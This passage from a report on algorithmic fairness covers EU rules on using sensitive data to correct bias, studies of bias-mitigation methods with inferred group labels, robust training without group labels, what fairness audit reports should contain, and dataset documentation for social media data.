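- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
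- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes correcting bias as a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The strictness of the test for processing personal data for this purpose was disputed. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, and according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement reinstated that standard.

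The change makes it easier for a platform to audit its own hate speech classifier, but Article 4a does not oblige it to do so. An outside researcher who audits the platform is neither a provider nor a deployer and needs another exception, such as users' consent. The ban on sharing also appears to prevent a platform from giving labels collected under this rule to an independent auditor. The auditor could write the analysis code and have the platform's staff run it, but would then have to trust the platform's data. Because of the deletion rule, a company that corrects a disparity needs new labels to check a year later whether the disparity has returned.

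A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but the proposal is not yet law. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used their right to request their own data to defend their working conditions. Data donation also depends on people requesting their own data, so any new limit on such requests could affect researchers too.

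### Reducing disparities with inferred labels

Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested how well six methods of reducing disparities work when some group labels are wrong.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Resampling | Adds copies of training examples from underrepresented groups and drops some from overrepresented ones |
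| Reweighting | Counts examples from underrepresented groups more heavily in training |
| Disparate impact remover | Adjusts the input variables so that their distributions match across groups |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the classifier against a second model that tries to guess the group from its predictions |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Trains the classifier repeatedly with changing penalties until it meets a fairness limit with as few errors as possible |
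| Threshold optimiser | Leaves the classifier alone and sets a separate cut-off for each group |

They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and the usual minimum is 0.8 (section 7).

Two of the datasets are standard in fairness research. COMPAS covers 7,214 criminal defendants in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend. The other covers 30,000 credit card customers and is used to predict who will default. Wang and Singh changed some of the true race or gender labels so that their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. The ratio generally improved as the labels became more accurate, while the classifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, hardly changed. It made little difference whether the wrong labels fell evenly on both groups or mostly on one.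 The six methods did about equally well with labels that were 70% to 80% accurate, but the threshold optimiser did best above 90%.

The third dataset was the tweets of 736 politicians, from which a classifier predicted whether each was a Democrat or a Republican. Three existing models inferred the politicians' gender. The best had a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, and all three were considerably better at recognising men. Without correction, the ratio between men and women was 0.52. The best method using inferred gender, exponentiated gradient reduction, raised it to 0.733, and the best method using true gender, the threshold optimiser, raised it to 0.939. Inferred gender therefore gave about half the improvement that true gender did and left the ratio below 0.8.

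When labels were about 75% accurate, all six methods did better than no correction on all three datasets. Compared with using true labels, the threshold optimiser and resampling lost the most, and the disparate impact remover lost the least. Wang and Singh recommend using inferred labels only if they are at least 75% accurate, and choosing a method that depends less on them if accuracy is near that minimum.

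This advice needs some caution for social media. The test set contained only a fifth of the politicians, about 147 people, so the differences of 2 to 5 points between methods on that dataset could easily be chance. The ratio also measures demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can fail. In Wang and Singh's earlier survey data, 31.8% of the men and 26.7% of the women owned guns, so a perfect classifier would have a ratio of 0.84. Resampling with true gender raised the ratio from 0.65 to 0.89, which is above that level. American women politicians are more likely than men to be Democrats, so the same problem probably affects the politicians' tweets. Two of the methods, the threshold optimiser and the disparate impact remover, also need a label for every new author, which adds errors each time someone uses the system.

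Wang and Singh could check the results against true labels, which a developer who has only inferred labels cannot do. In the example from section 7, a platform removes 20% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's, but labels that are right 80% of the time give rates of 18% and 12%. Suppose the platform then scales removals up or down until posts labelled A and posts labelled B both have a rate of 15%. The gap measured with these labels is now zero, but the true rates are 18.3% and 11.7%, so two-thirds of the original gap remains. The platform also now removes 25% of the fifth of group A's posts that carry the wrong label, up from 20%. A small sample of authors who have stated their own group would reveal the remaining gap.

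### Training without group labels

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each example. A model can achieve a low average while doing badly on a small group. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss under the least favourable weighting of the examples. In one common version, the model's parameters *θ* are chosen to minimise

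max over *w* of Σ *wᵢ* × *lossᵢ*(*θ*), where the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(*αn*)

Here *n* is the number of examples and *α* is the smallest share of the data that the developer wants to protect. The cap stops the weights from concentrating on a few examples, so the largest possible weighted loss is the average loss over the fraction *α* of examples with the highest loss. With 1,200 posts and *α* set to 10%, that is the average over the 120 posts with the highest loss. No group that wrote at least 10% of the posts can have a higher average loss than this, so reducing it limits the loss for every such group, even when the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group.

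Adversarially reweighted learning, introduced by Lahoti and colleagues in 2020, uses two models. One learns the task, and the other, the adversary, gives more weight to the kinds of examples on which the task model does badly. The adversary uses only the recorded features and the task labels, so it is less likely than the first method to give extra weight to scattered labelling mistakes, which have no pattern. However, it can only find groups that the features help to distinguish.

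This approach assumes that examples with high errors come from disadvantaged groups, according to Wang and Singh's 2025 review. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 40 of group B's 100 training posts and 160 of group A's 900. Group B's error rate is more than twice as high (40% against 18%), but 80% of the mistakes are on group A's posts. If the method increases the weight of every post the model got wrong, most of the extra weight goes to group A.

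Labelling errors make this worse. If annotators marked a few harmless posts in a dialect as abusive, a model that correctly classifies them as harmless will have a high loss on them, and robust training will push it to learn the annotators' mistake. If they marked most such posts as abusive, the model will reproduce the mistake (section 5) and have a low loss on them, so robust training will not correct it.

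These methods are a reasonable choice when the task labels are reliable and the developer suspects that a small group has too few examples. With these methods alone, the developer still cannot report whether any particular group is better off. The developer can check this on a small sample with known groups, which is much easier to collect than group labels for the whole training set.

### How much missing labels change an audit's advice

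An audit often ends by recommending one method of reducing a disparity. In a revised version of the audit study mentioned in section 1, Tomar examined how much that recommendation depends on having complete labels. The data came from a US census survey, not social media, and the four tasks included predicting people's income and employment. Tomar repeated the audit for 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. Each audit compared five candidates:

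- ordinary training
- reweighting
- feature mixing, which blends examples from different states and years
- group mixing, which blends examples from different groups
- separate thresholds for each group, chosen to satisfy equalised odds

Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it more often, in 53.8%. Tomar acknowledges that the two figures are not quite comparable, because only the reruns drew different people from the data. A rerun on the same people would probably change the recommendation less often.

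A more important limit is that Tomar hid the labels only from the five methods, and still used everyone's race and sex to measure disparities and choose the best method. The study suggests that a developer can sometimes train with partial labels, but it doesn't show that an auditor can measure disparities without them. An auditor of social media posts usually lacks these labels.

When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, more often than in a rerun, because some of the candidates had become identical. Without group labels, reweighting gives every example the same weight and group mixing has nothing to mix, so both produce the same model as ordinary training, even if the developer reports having applied a remedy. In 42.0% of these decisions the three tied for first place, and the audit chose between them alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced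 the rate of changed recommendations to 43.7%.

The thresholds narrowed the equalised odds gap between combined race-and-sex groups by 8.7 percentage points but reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served group. Balanced accuracy, which the thresholds were designed to maximise, fell less, by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-served group.

The classifier from section 1 shows why this happens. It catches 80% of group A's abusive posts and wrongly flags 10% of its acceptable ones. For group B, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. If its scores can't be used to reduce group B's error rates, the only way to satisfy equalised odds is to raise group A's. The platform would then miss 40 of group A's 100 abusive posts instead of 20, and wrongly flag 180 acceptable ones instead of 90. Overall accuracy would fall from 86.8% to 77.7% with no gain for group B, which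 researchers call levelling down. Collecting more of group B's posts, or having people who know its dialect relabel them, costs more but could improve the classifier for group B.

Wang and Singh found almost no loss of balanced accuracy from the same type of method, but they had only two groups and required equal rates of favourable predictions, not equal error rates. Tomar compared about a dozen groups. With more groups, it is more likely that the model performs badly on one and that the thresholds reduce performance on the others to the same level.

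### What an audit report should contain

Tomar proposes nine items that every audit report should include. The last column gives the reason for each and, where relevant, results from the census audits that illustrate it.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method the audit could have recommended | With three candidates instead of five, hiding labels changed the choice in 33.8% of cases instead of 37.3% |
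| 2. Selection rule | The fairness measure, the accuracy loss allowed and how the audit breaks ties | Only 1.7% of the cases in which thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap were accurate enough to be recommended |
| 3. Identical models | Which candidates make the same predictions | Counting them separately raised the rate of changed recommendations from 43.7% to 60.2% when no labels were available |
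| 4. Rerun baseline | How often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels | A 37.3% rate of change looks large until readers see the 53.8% for reruns |
| 5. Labels available | The share of labels present and the number of people with none | Readers would otherwise have to take the coverage on trust |
| 6. Cause of missing labels | Whether labels are missing at random or more often for some groups, and which | An overall share can hide a group with almost no labels |
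| 7. Combined groups | Gaps between groups such as Black women and White men, alongside those for race and sex alone | Narrowing the gaps for race and for sex can still leave one combination worse off |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy in any group, beside overall accuracy | Equal losses of 13.3 points suggested that thresholds harmed everyone, not one group |
| 9. Worst-served group | Which group it is, and how often this changes in a rerun | It changed in 73.4% of the cases in which thresholds harmed a combined group, but also in 58.4% of reruns without any correction |

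Most of these items take little extra work. The first three describe choices the auditor has already made, the rerun takes only computing time, and the last three use measures the audit already calculates. The fourth is harder when labels are permanently missing, because the baseline requires complete labels. An auditor of social media posts could calculate the baseline on the subset of authors who have stated their group, and also rerun the audit with a second proxy to see whether the conclusion holds.

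New York City already requires some of these items. Tomar notes that the city's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, requires published audits to compare outcomes by sex, race and combinations of the two, and to count the people whose group is unknown. The city's rules also let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Applying that exclusion to the recommendation experiment in section 5 would have removed the Asian authors, who were 17 of 1,000.

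Dropping small groups is common in research too. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 publications on fairness in machine learning. Of the 59 that used COMPAS and described their handling of race clearly enough to reconstruct, 38 discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six categories. More recently, Wang and Singh (2025) merged groups by comparing Black defendants with everyone else. Merging simplifies the analysis, but the results no longer show how the system treats Asian or Native American defendants.

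These choices can change which model seems fairest. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that had prepared the same data on a Portuguese bank's customers in seven different ways. They ranked 13 models on each version. Rankings by F1 score were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but rankings by equalised odds had an average correlation of only 0.04. A model that ranked second for fairness in one version ranked second-worst in another. An audit report should therefore list the name and size of every group merged or dropped, in addition to Tomar's nine items. Simson and colleagues recommend keeping small groups and reporting the uncertainty in their results.

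Tomar has not yet tested the standard on the regulators and purchasers who would use it. The standard also assumes that the people in the data represent those whom the system affects. It has no item for how the people in the data were selected, so that information has to come from whoever built the dataset.

### What dataset documentation should add

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for documenting datasets. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why and how they made it. Data statements are designed for text. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) lists their fields, which include the variety of language, the demographics of the speakers (the text's authors) and annotators, the situation in which people wrote, and the genre and topic.

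Creators of social media datasets often cannot fill in the data statement fields that describe who wrote the text. The data statement in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) gives the national variety of seven languages, such as the Bangla of Bangladesh and the Persian of Iran, but not of Hindi, because the Hindi text came from Twitter. It describes the 12 annotators in detail (ten men and two women, aged 18 to 30, all middle class) but gives no demographic information about the people who wrote the text, because the original sources had none. It also states that all the text came from native speakers, which is hard to know about Twitter users. Even so, because the data statement admits the gap, users can see that they should not rely on the dataset to compare groups.

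*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, by Fröhling, Sen and colleagues (2023), provides a questionnaire designed for data from online platforms. It combines datasheets with the error framework described in section 1. Several of its questions address missing people and variables: what the target population is, which user groups the search terms systematically exclude, whether information is missing from individual posts in a way that could cause bias, and whether the creators inferred any personal attributes. Another is whether the dataset lets users adjust results to a target population and, if so, whether the information needed to do so is inferred or self-reported.

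The answers are most useful when they include numbers that a later researcher can calculate with. Five additions would make the earlier sections' corrections possible:

- **Authors.** The number of authors and the share of posts written by the ten most active. The questionnaire asks for the number of posts but not of authors, so a creator could answer every question about the Waseem and Hovy tweets without mentioning that one account wrote 99% of the racist ones.
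- **Selection.** Each post's chance of selection, where the creators know it, and the exact search terms and dates where they do not.
- **A comparison sample.** A small random sample from the same platform and period, collected without the search terms, so that users can see what the search left out.
- **Losses.** The number of posts in each category at collection, and how many have since disappeared.
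- **Inferred labels.** The tool and its version, the share of authors it left unlabelled, and its accuracy for each group, measured on authors who stated their own.

For the last of these, an entry might include the share of authors whose gender a model inferred, say 90%, and its accuracy among 500 authors who had stated their gender, say 85% for men and 70% for women. An auditor could then test how far such errors might have shrunk or widened a disparity, which would not be possible with only an overall accuracy of 78%.

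All of these figures describe groups or posts, so a publisher can usually release them without revealing any individual's race or health. A count of one or two can identify someone, however, so the publisher may have to give a range for very small groups. Creators should record the figures during collection. *The State of AI Ethics Report* recommends writing data statements for older datasets as well, but warns that they will be less complete unless someone kept strict records. For example, nobody can now count the posts that a search missed in 2016 if the platform has since deleted them.
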